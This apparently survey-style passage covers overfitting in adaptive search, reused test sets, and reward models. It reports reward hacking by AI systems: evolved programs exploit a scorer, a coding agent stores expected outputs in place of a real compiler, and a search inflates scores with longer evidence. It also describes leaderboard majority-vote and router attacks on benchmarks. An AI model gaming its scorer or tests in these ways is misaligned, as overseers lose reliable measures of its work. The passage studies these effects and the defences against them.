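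The paper reports that two of the four evolutionary frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but its table lists three above that level, with 3 of 8, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6 problems. Of the 30 cases, 9 improved on both sets of tests, 9 overfit, and 12 showed no change on the private tests. The three overfit cases for the framework EvoX lost only 1, 3 and 45 rating points, while the worst cases in the other frameworks lost 489, 1,610 and 1,995.

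The choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of framework did. On one problem, three of the four frameworks overfit. On another, one framework gained 1,606 private rating points and another lost 1,610, although both had improved their public scores. The study did not compare the frameworks with independent sampling.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five optimization tasks with GPT-5 mini. They made 40 runs of 200 proposed programs for each combination of method and task. For each task, they also sampled 8,000 programs independently. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent program because its prompt included earlier programs. With the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's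 in 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three, it was 23% to 28% higher, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points in a triangle.

Evolution's average lead was 7% at equal token cost and 9% at equal numbers of proposed programs. The second comparison is closer to one at equal numbers of queries, so adaptive search gained far less per query than it does in the linear example. On four of the five tasks, a fresh program was nearly as good as a modification of an earlier one. The lead also depends on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 30% at equal token cost on the three computer-systems tasks.

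These figures exclude programs that exploited the scorer. On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one evolutionary method at first seemed to beat independent sampling by a factor of five. Its best program scheduled only three transactions, and the scorer accepted it. After the researchers removed such programs, the lead fell to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all exploited the scorer this way. A search that builds on its best programs can therefore multiply an exploit once it finds one, much as reinforcement learning does.

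It is less clear that evolution was more likely to find the trick. The 120 evolutionary runs proposed 24,000 programs in total, and only 3 runs ended with the trick as their best program. If independent sampling found it at the same rate per program, 8,000 draws would contain one example on average and none about 37% of the time. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence of a difference.

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) describes an evolutionary system that wrote programs that call language models to solve coding problems or find scientific papers. Borthwick measured held-out scores at five points in each of four runs, and they rose every time, although the training sets contained only 66 or 100 examples.

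Several features of the system may explain this. It drew a new random batch of 14 to 20 examples each round, so no single batch determined the result. Its instructions repeatedly stated that the goal was to do well on unseen problems. The searches were short, with 14 to 23 rounds in the submitted runs. Borthwick didn't test versions without these features, so their separate effects are unknown.

The held-out check also covers only some kinds of error. In the paper-finding task, a language-model judge graded most of the answers, and the same judge scored both the training and held-out examples at these five points. New examples can reveal that a program has adapted to the training questions, but not that it has learned to raise the judge's scores without improving its answers. An early run had raised its score by submitting longer evidence for each paper, until Borthwick imposed a limit. The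 coding task provides stronger evidence because it used hidden execution tests instead of a judge.

### Equal-budget comparisons in other fields

In image generation, independent sampling can be riskier than adaptive search. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, and a search can look for starting noise that produces a high-scoring image. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) warns that drawing this noise independently can quickly overfit to the scorer's biases, because the draws range over the whole space of possible noise. Zero-order search is adaptive. It makes small changes to one starting point and keeps those that raise the score. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) uses this method to reduce exploitation of the scorer.

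Zero-order search is safer only while it stays close to its starting point. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) reports that zero-order search with a large radius sometimes produced completely white images when the score rewarded brightness, and single-color images when it rewarded compressibility. Reducing the radius prevented this. Similarly, in the linear example with a hidden penalty, the distance a search traveled mattered more than whether it was adaptive.

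Some studies do compare methods at equal budgets. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) measure the budget by the number of images scored. Their method draws a batch of starting noises, shifts its sampling toward the best ones, and repeats. It changes only the low-frequency part of the noise, which controls the overall structure of the image. They report better results than competing methods for the same budget, and argue that this restriction prevents the search from exploiting fine visual details that fool the scorer.

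The nearest comparisons to hyperparameter tuning come from automated research and program search. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a language model proposes ways to improve the training of a small language model. An evolutionary search that tested 80 ideas per round matched best-of-n in the first round and beat it in later rounds, given the same total number of ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs and tuned only their numerical constants, using earlier results to choose the next values. With 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the evolutionary run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. Both results concern the score that the search was trying to raise, so they show that some searches raise it faster than others, but not that they exploit its errors faster.

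An experiment to isolate the effect of adaptivity would need to fix the scorer, the number of queries and the range of possible candidates, and check the results against something closer to the true reward. The method in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) could be a starting point. Its settings control how early and how strongly scores affect which unfinished images the search continues, so researchers can vary it gradually from best-of-n to a search that concentrates on the highest-scoring images. Molecule design would also suit such an experiment, because chemists can make the selected molecules and measure the properties that the scorer predicted.

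## How many adaptive queries a fixed test set can answer

Experiments on search leave the effect of adaptivity unclear, but mathematicians can isolate it for test sets. With n examples, an analyst who writes down every question before seeing any answers can get accurate answers to a number of questions that grows exponentially with n. If an adversary instead chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, no fast method can accurately answer more than about n² questions in general. Ordinary developers have done far less damage than an adversary could, but some of the reasons don't apply to automated search.

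### Questions fixed in advance

A statistical query is a request for the population average of a function that gives each example a number from 0 to 1. If the function is 1 for questions a model answers correctly and 0 for the rest, this average is the model's true accuracy. Dwork and colleagues chose this form because it also covers correlations, error rates and most standard analyses. Since nobody can examine the whole population, the obvious answer is the function's average over the test set, a hidden random sample of n examples.

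If the analyst chose the query without using the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a bad answer:

P(sample average is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε²n).

With k such queries, the chance that at least one answer is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. It stays below β if

n ≥ ln(2k/β) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.02 and β = 0.05, one query requires about 4,600 examples and a million queries require about 21,900. Each tenfold increase in k adds only about 2,900 examples.

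### The majority-vote attack

This guarantee disappears once earlier scores influence later queries. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the problem with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The test set has n hidden yes/no labels, and the leaderboard reports the accuracy of any list of guesses. The attacker then does the following:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or more.
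3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

With 4,000 labels, the scores of random lists have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points around 50%. The kept lists average 50.6%, so each has a 50.6% chance of being right about any given label. One such list is almost worthless, but a vote among hundreds of them adds up their small advantages. A normal approximation gives these leaderboard scores:

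| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The attacker never looks at the questions and learns nothing about how to answer new ones. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. The final submission scored well on the leaderboard but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, far too finely to hide differences of half a point.

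When k is small compared with n, the false gain is about 0.23 × √(k/n), a growth rate that Blum and Hardt prove. As in the linear example of adaptive search, the advantage comes from combining all the scores in a single adaptive step.

A test set would need about 127 million labels to keep the false gain from a million lists below 2 points, compared with 21,900 for a million fixed queries. Using fresh examples for every query would be safe but would take even more labels, about 22 billion for a million separate samples of 21,900.

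### Slightly wrong answers

In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues showed that a test set can answer many more adaptive queries if the exact averages stay hidden. Their fast method adds independent random noise to each average and, ignoring constants and logarithms, requires √k/ε^2.5 examples instead of k/ε². Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, extended this approach beyond averages and used it to build a reusable holdout. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, reduced the requirement to √k/ε², which is about a seventh of the earlier figure at ε = 0.02.

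| How the analyst asks and the test set answers | Growth of the required sample | A million queries at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries, exact averages | ln k / ε² | 21,900 |
| Adaptive queries, noisy averages | √k / ε² | 2.5 million, before constants and logarithms |
| Adaptive queries, exact averages | k / ε² | at least 127 million |
| Adaptive queries, fresh examples each time | k × ln k / ε² | 22 billion |

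A test set of n examples can answer on the order of n²ε⁴ adaptive queries, where ε is the permitted error. At a fixed ε, the number of queries grows as n². Halving ε divides that number by 16.

*Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) keeps the √k growth but makes the error depend on how much each query varies. The method evaluates a query on small subsamples and returns an approximate median of the results, chosen so that it reveals little about any single example. For a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, the error guarantee is about ten times tighter than one based on the largest possible variation.

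### Why privacy protects against overfitting

The proofs rely on differential privacy, which researchers originally developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomized procedure is differentially private if changing one example barely changes the probability of any result. For every set R of possible outputs,

P(output in R) ≤ e^η × P(output in R after changing one example) + δ,

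where η and δ are small.

The definition concerns probabilities because small changes in a number can have large consequences. Suppose an analyst asks one question if an average is below 0.5 and a different one if it is above. Changing one example might move the average from 0.4999 to 0.5001, which would change the next question and the rest of the analysis. If the analyst sees only a noisy version of the average, the same change barely affects the probability of asking either question. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives this as the reason the theory needs stability in the distribution of outputs.

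The argument that private answers hold for the population starts from the fact that anything the analyst computes from private answers is also private. The analyst and the noisy test set therefore form one private procedure that outputs the next query. This is true for any analyst who has no other access to the examples.

Suppose one example in the sample is replaced with a fresh one before the analysis begins. Because the procedure is private, it would choose each possible query with nearly the same probability as before, so the query's expected value on the original example would also be nearly the same. After the replacement, the original example has no influence on the choice of query, so it is like any other member of the population, and the query's expected value on it is the expected population average.

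The same comparison works for every example in the sample. Averaging over all of them shows that the expected sample average and the expected population average of the chosen query differ by at most

e^η − 1 + δ.

With η = 0.01 and a negligible δ, the difference is about one percentage point.

The argument so far covers only averages, so a few queries could still be badly misleading. Bassily and colleagues rule this out with a thought experiment in which a thousand analysts each have a separate private test set, and a monitor who knows the true population picks the most misleading query that any of them asked. The monitor's choice depends only on private outputs, so it is private too, and a version of the same argument applies to it. If each analyst had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a badly misleading query, the monitor would find one most of the time, which would contradict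 the argument.

The last step is to account for the noise. If the noisy answer is close to the sample average, and the sample average is close to the population average, then the noisy answer is also close to the population average.

The √k comes from the way privacy losses accumulate. Changing one of n examples moves an average by at most 1/n, so noise of size s limits the privacy loss from one answer to about 1/(ns). Over k adaptive answers, the losses partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and the total is about √k/(ns). For errors of at most ε, both this total and the noise can be no larger than about ε. Setting s = ε and √k/(nε) = ε gives

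n ≈ √k/ε².

The constants can be large. The version of the theorem in *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) requires a total privacy loss of at most ε/64 and noisy answers within ε/8 of the sample averages. These requirements alone multiply the sample by 64 × 8 = 512, raising the 2.5 million examples in the table to about 1.3 billion, ten times the minimum for exact averages under the majority-vote attack. The sample needed for noisy answers grows more slowly, but with these constants it falls below that minimum only beyond roughly 100 million queries. Later proofs have reduced the constants, but a developer with a few thousand test examples can't assume that noise will make millions of queries safe.

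### Why the limit is about n²

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved the first general limit in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*. They construct an analyst who knows the population but not which n examples are in the sample. The analyst uses queries to identify almost all of those examples, then asks a query on which the sample is misleading.

The queries are based on fingerprinting codes, which were designed to catch film pirates. A studio puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Even if several customers combine their copies to disguise the source, the studio can identify at least one of them from the marks left in the pirated copy. In the proof, the hidden examples correspond to the customers, and the query answers to the pirated copy. Accurate answers have to reflect the hidden examples, so they reveal those examples.

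Hardt and Ullman's attack needs about n² queries to identify each example, or n³ in all. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, reduced the total to about n² with a code that traces culprits while the queries are still being made. This is like a broadcaster cutting off each pirate as soon as it identifies them, while the series is still running. Since the noise method can answer about n² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, this result nearly settles how many queries fast methods can answer.

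Both results assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The analyst uses encryption that a fast method can't break to hide how each query behaves on examples outside the sample. The number of attributes per example must also grow faster than the logarithm of n. Otherwise a large sample would contain nearly every possible example in about the right proportions, and exact averages would be safe. If each example has on the order of n² attributes, the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

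With fewer attributes, slow methods can do much better. Dwork and colleagues gave one for which the sample grows only with a power of log k, and Bassily and colleagues improved it to

√(ln N) × ln k / ε³,

apart from some logarithmic factors, where N is the number of different examples that could exist. One such method maintains an estimate of how common every possible example is. It answers from that estimate when it can, and consults the real sample only when the estimate is far off. Its running time is therefore at least proportional to N. For texts of 500 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, N is more than 10^2,300, so nobody could run it.

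A fast method is possible when the analyst rarely adapts. Suppose a million queries come in 20 batches, and the analyst looks at the scores only between batches. A separate sample of 21,900 examples for each batch would be enough, or about 438,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues showed how to get a similar guarantee without knowing where the batches begin and end. Their method switches to fresh examples only when it detects overfitting, so adaptation that doesn't cause overfitting requires few additional examples.

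### What happened to ImageNet and Kaggle

Unlike the attackers in these proofs, most developers only want better models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much almost a decade of model tuning had reduced the reliability of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the most heavily used test sets in image recognition. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible to make new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

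Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, more than the sampling error of about one point. The newest models generally lost less than older ones. If years of tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most feedback. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The models also stayed in nearly the same order.

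The more likely cause was a slight difference in how hard the images were. The team made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled photographs, but varied how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third. A small, systematic difference in how images were chosen thus affected accuracy more than any visible overfitting from years of reuse.

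This comparison can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues note that checking this would require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

Kaggle organizers divide a competition's test set at random, show scores on the public part during the competition, and use the private part to choose the winner. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited these competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting.

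The analysis focused on 34 competitions scored by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of them, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. In the exception, the organizers confirmed that the two parts of the test set were not comparable. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, public and private accuracy usually differed by less than one percentage point. Two competitions had larger differences, but one had only 90 public test examples and the other had data from only seven people.

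There was some overfitting. In many competitions, public and private scores differed by more than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, however, even a tiny difference is statistically detectable. Submissions based on similar models also tend to deviate together, which the statistical test did not account for.

Overfitting in ordinary practice is much smaller than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality competition with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test examples. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, a difference that chance could explain. A majority-vote attack with 1,785 random lists on 3,600 yes/no labels would have produced a false accuracy of about 65%.

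### Possible reasons for the small damage

One explanation is that developers' models resemble one another. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers train most image classifiers with similar algorithms on the same data, and that the CIFAR-10 models shared many errors. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that models are also similar on Kaggle, where many participants use the same software libraries.

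Luck affects comparisons less when the models are similar. Suppose two models are each 70% accurate. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 42% of questions, and on a 1,000-question test the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. If exactly one is right on only 5% of questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. When a developer picks the highest scorer from many similar models, luck therefore inflates its score less.

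Developers may also use only part of the feedback. If they ignore small differences and build only on clear improvements, most scores have no effect on what they try next. Blum and Hardt turned this habit into a leaderboard rule, the Ladder. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) mentions work by Zrnic and Hardt that proves better bounds for several kinds of less adaptive analyst.

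A third explanation applies to tests with many classes, such as ImageNet with its 1,000. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Feldman and colleagues that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes. The majority-vote attack shows why. With two classes, a slight advantage for the right one is enough to win a majority, but with 1,000, the right one may get slightly more votes than average and still lose to another class.

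Recht and colleagues found little evidence to decide between similar models and limited use of feedback.

### Whether the same reasons protect an automated optimizer

How similar an optimizer's candidates are depends on what it can change. If it adjusts only a few training settings, its candidates will probably resemble one another as much as human developers' models do. A search over programs has no such restriction. For example, the coding agent that replaced its C compiler with a table of stored outputs produced something very different from its earlier attempts.

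An optimizer limits its use of feedback only if someone programs it to. Reinforcement learning responds to every difference in score, however small, and an evolutionary search can keep a program that gets just one more test example right than its competitors. Automated search can also make far more queries than a team of people who have to design every model by hand, because each additional query takes little effort.

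Having many classes helps only if the optimizer has to guess among all of them. An optimizer that starts with two good models can reduce each question to a choice between their answers, which brings back the two-label case. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model benchmarks this way. Their program submitted thousands of random routers, which sent each question to one of two language models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. Even when the leaderboard revealed only new record scores, the combined router falsely appeared to be the best model in 49% of trials on average. The program was built to overfit, so this figure doesn't show how often an ordinary optimizer would.

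The *Overtuning* study offers better evidence on that question, because its optimizers were simply looking for good training settings. In about 40% of runs, the search overtuned, meaning that it ended with settings that did worse on new data than ones it had selected earlier. Overtuning was much less common when each candidate was scored by five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which averages over 25 splits of the data, instead of on one holdout. Automated search can thus be fairly safe when its choices are narrow and its scores are precise.

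Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, give a bound that also covers searches with more freedom, such as automated prompt writing. They measure how much information about the test examples the final choice contains. If this is κ nats and the score is an average over m examples, the expected overstatement is at most

√(κ/(2m)).

They also prove that some searches come close to this limit. Choosing the best of 64 fixed prompts uses at most ln 64, or 4.2 nats, of information, so with 10,000 examples the score is too high by at most 1.4 points on average. This information adds up over successive rounds, so after 100 rounds in which the optimizer learns only which of 64 new prompts won, the limit is 14 points. An optimizer that sees all 6,400 scores can exceed that limit. On 10,000 yes/no labels, a majority-vote attack with 6,400 random lists of answers would score about 67%,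 or 17 points above its true accuracy.

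## Which results about test sets apply to a reward model

The theorems about reused test sets cover only sampling error. Reward models also have systematic errors from their annotators, their rubrics or the language models they are built on, and checking against a second scorer built the same way would not reveal them.

### The correspondence

| Reused test set | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Hidden sample of test examples | Preference data behind the scorer |
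| Analyst who chooses the next question | Optimizer that chooses the next answers |
| Submitted model | Candidate answer or policy |
| Average over the sample | Proxy score |
| Average over the population | True reward |

In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues write that optimization shifts a policy toward answers that the preference data barely covers. They liken this shift to the feedback loops in adaptive data analysis and to selective inference, the statistics of results reported because they stood out. They don't derive a bound from this resemblance.

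The resemblance is also incomplete because preference optimization moves the answers that need scoring away from the ones the data describes, whereas the test-set theory covers an analyst's changing questions about a fixed population.

### Why the bounds don't cover a single answer

A test set can estimate the average of any quantity over the population it was drawn from. If the quantity lies between 0 and 1, changing one of the n examples moves the estimate by at most 1/n, and the √k bounds depend on this limit. A reward model instead returns the value of one fixed function at one answer. The true reward of a new answer is not an average over the population of comparisons. If annotators never saw anything like that answer, its score depends on how the network extrapolates.

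Even for answers that annotators did see, a single comparison can shift the learned rewards by far more than 1/n. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins that one comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best-fitting scores put C infinitely far above A, because a larger lead always makes the result more probable. An optimizer would then choose C, even though its true reward is 0. By contrast, changing one example in a test set of 1,001 would move a model's measured accuracy by at most 0.001.

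Actual reward models don't produce infinite scores, because training stops early and a network's scores for similar answers move together. But more data doesn't eliminate the problem. Fitted scores converge to the true ones if the Bradley-Terry model is right and each pair keeps a fixed share of a growing dataset. However, for any given number of comparisons above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which one answer is so rare that the fit has at least a 9% chance of being arbitrarily bad. A language model can write a vast number of answers that rare, and optimization can make one of them common.

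This is sampling error, because another sample might have given the opposite result, but the theorems still don't limit it. A reward model can therefore have much larger sampling errors on particular answers than would be expected from the number of comparisons it was trained on.

### Errors that new data would repeat

Call the score that the same training procedure would give with unlimited comparisons of the same kind the limiting score. Then

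proxy score − true reward = (proxy score − limiting score) + (limiting score − true reward).

The first difference is sampling error and the second is systematic error. The test-set theory has no term for systematic error because it defines the correct answer as the population average. If the test questions are poorly chosen, the theorems still hold, but they guarantee an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

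*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when similar working conditions shift annotators' judgments in the same direction, a reward model will learn that shift, whereas random labeling mistakes tend to cancel. One of its examples is a shift in preference probability from 50% to 53%, which in a Bradley-Terry fit adds ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points, to the favored answer's lead. The standard error of the fitted lead is also about 0.12 points with 280 relevant comparisons and falls to 0.012 with 28,000, but the bias remains 0.12.

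### Cases where the correspondence is close

Suppose a developer compares training runs by their average proxy score on 1,000 validation prompts. This is an average over a sample, so the theorems apply once the scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They limit how far the average on these prompts can exceed the average over all prompts of that kind. Both are averages of proxy scores, though, so a policy whose answers the reward model overrates on every prompt would score well on both. The theorems also assume that the optimizer receives only the averages. They don't cover training prompts, because the policy is trained on those and can learn a separate answer to each.

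A fixed test suite is similar if its tests are a random sample of possible inputs and the search sees only the pass rate. New tests of the same kind would expose a program that stores the expected outputs, like the fake C compiler in the *SpecBench* experiments. But if each test covers a single feature, any number of new ones could miss the flaw in the same study's database programs, which handled features separately but failed when a task combined them.

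The third close case is a reward model's dependence on individual comparisons, which plays the role of the 1/n in a test set. If two answers have each won half of 40 comparisons, reversing one result changes the fitted difference between their scores by 0.1 points. With 4,000 comparisons the change is 0.001. For a neural network, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of giving one comparison slightly more weight as

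effect on output = −(gradient of output) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of that comparison's loss).

The last gradient describes how the comparison affects the network's parameters. The inverse Hessian, which depends on the curvature of the total loss, describes how easily the parameters move given all the other comparisons. The first gradient converts that movement into a change in the output. The formula assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, so it is an approximation for large networks.

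Min and colleagues used this method to look for biased labels. They trained a reward model on 15,000 comparisons after reversing 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. They then looked for the comparisons that most worsened the model's performance on a validation set in which the better answers were concise. The method found the reversed labels more reliably than the alternatives they tried, including asking GPT-4o. In the original data, people checked 100 of the labels the method flagged and judged 47 to be wrong.

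The method can find a systematic bias only because the researchers chose validation data without that bias. If the validation labels had come from annotators who also favored length, the biased comparisons would have seemed to improve the scorer.

### Evidence of systematic error

Over-optimization can occur even when every label is correct. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold scorer supplied all the labels, so they were correct by the experiment's own standard. The proxies still made errors because they had seen only some of the possible comparisons and because of their own limitations as models. The team suspected that two scorers with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it through more data or a larger network, and found weak support for this. Human annotators add biases that this setup leaves out.

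*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers with people. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The scorers disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. A majority of three votes is noisy, so even a perfect scorer would disagree with it sometimes. But the reward models chose jargon-heavy and vague answers much more often than people did, which random disagreement would not explain.

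All four reward models in the study were trained on the same roughly 77,000 comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. Training on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%. The added pairs helped because they were deliberately different from the original data.

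Reward models can also inherit errors from the language models they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked ten reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked words about love and friendship lower. The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The difference shrank as the number of training comparisons grew from 13,000 to 106,000, and about 100,000 were needed to largely offset it. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000. Another group's reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's training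 method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

This kind of error falls between sampling error and systematic error. Replacing the first 50,000 comparisons with another 50,000 would leave the same bias, but adding several hundred thousand might remove it.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found errors that came mainly from preference training. The language models they started from had different racial and gender biases, but the reward models trained from them had similar ones. For example, the reward models consistently favored prefixes containing "woman" over other gender prefixes when the answer was the same. Two scorers can therefore share errors from their data even if they are built on different language models. Scorers trained on different data can also share errors if they start from the same model.

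### Two reward models from one dataset

The best-known attempt to measure overfitting to a reward model uses the idea of a test set. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split about 140,000 comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They used reinforcement learning to optimize language models against a reward model from one half (the training scorer) and checked the results with reward models from the other half (the test scorers). The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

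The two scorers agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the training scorer gave the higher average. The gap grew at higher scores, and larger reward models were more robust. Answers in these runs were at most 32 tokens long, so the policies had little opportunity to exploit a preference for length.

The meaning of the gap is clearer if each score is written as a sum:

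training score = true reward + shared error + error from the first half

test score = true reward + shared error + error from the second half

Subtracting the test scorer's score from the queried scorer's score removes the true reward and the error the two scorers share. The optimizer never queried the test scorer, so it could not select for accidents in the second half, and their effect would average roughly zero over many random splits. The difference therefore estimates how much the optimizer gained from accidents in the first half.

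Suppose the training score rises by 3 points and the test score by 2.4. Then about 0.6 points of the training gain are sampling error. The other 2.4 could be all true reward, or 1.5 points of true reward and 0.9 of error that the two scorers share. We can't tell which from this experiment. Bai and colleagues call their results inconclusive because the two scorers may fail in the same ways.

Their caution was justified. Both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, and at one stage roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and both scorers could learn that preference. The scorers also started from the same kind of language model, so they could share the biases that Christian and colleagues describe.

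The experiment may also overstate the sampling error of a scorer trained on all the data. In a standard Bradley-Terry fit, sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data would reduce it by about 30%.

A comparison with people can detect some of the error that two scorers share. The team had crowdworkers compare successive versions of a later model, and the team's reward model predicted considerably more improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. But much of the gap arose because the two tests differed. For the predictions, each version added one answer to a conversation written by other models, while in the human test the versions being compared wrote every answer. Even a perfectly matched test would not have revealed the crowdworkers' own mistakes, such as their liking for broken links.

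### Judging with and without the rubric

The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues further separate the sources of error. Rubric scores rose on prompts outside the training set, so the model had not merely memorized answers to its training prompts. The panel of stronger judges applied the same rubrics and found that the training judge had given credit the answers didn't deserve. The exploitation rate measures this false credit. Neither check could show whether the rubrics described a good answer.

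To test that, the team had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubrics and once without. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points.

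The rubrics suggest an explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% went to avoiding faults or to claims the judge had to verify. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first category and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be wrong or tedious. The evidence is correlational, since the team did not test whether training with reweighted rubrics removed the decline.

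When the strong judge replaced the weak one in training, overall quality still fell, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The judges without rubrics were also language models with their own biases, so their judgments are not the true reward either. But the same models gave opposite results with and without the rubrics, so most of the disagreement must come from the rubrics rather than from differences between judges.

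No theorem about reused test sets would have predicted this result. Even with a million prompts, the rubrics would have favored the same long, complete answers, and limiting queries would only have delayed the decline.

### A test for safeguards

Developers should therefore ask which part of a reward model's error a safeguard addresses. One test is to imagine having unlimited comparisons from the same annotators on the same kinds of answers. If the safeguard would no longer help, it protects only against sampling error. This is true of checking a policy with a second scorer trained on the other half of the data, because with unlimited data the two scorers would agree even where both are wrong.

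Validation data chosen to expose a known bias can still reveal a systematic error, but only the one the developer thought to look for. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy limits both kinds of error, because the bound based on KL divergence depends on the size of the errors, not their source. Keeping it close also limits how much the policy can improve.

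## Adding noise to the scores

Adding random noise to a test set's averages lets researchers answer far more adaptive questions than they could with exact averages. Noise can also protect a reward model that picks one answer from a batch, and a moderate amount sometimes improves the choice. Over a whole training run, however, the noise needed to protect the preference data would make the scores useless. Developers can avoid this by adding the noise once, while they train the reward model, but errors that the annotators share would remain.

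### Noisy best-of-n

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) propose a private form of best-of-n meant to stop anyone who sees the chosen answers from working out the content of a particular comparison in the reward model's training data.

1. Draw n answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Add independent noise to each score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution of scale b = 2Δ/ε.
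3. Return the answer with the highest noisy score.

The sensitivity Δ is the most that changing one comparison could change any answer's score. The privacy parameter ε is the same as η in the earlier definition of differential privacy. A Gumbel distribution is bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the right.

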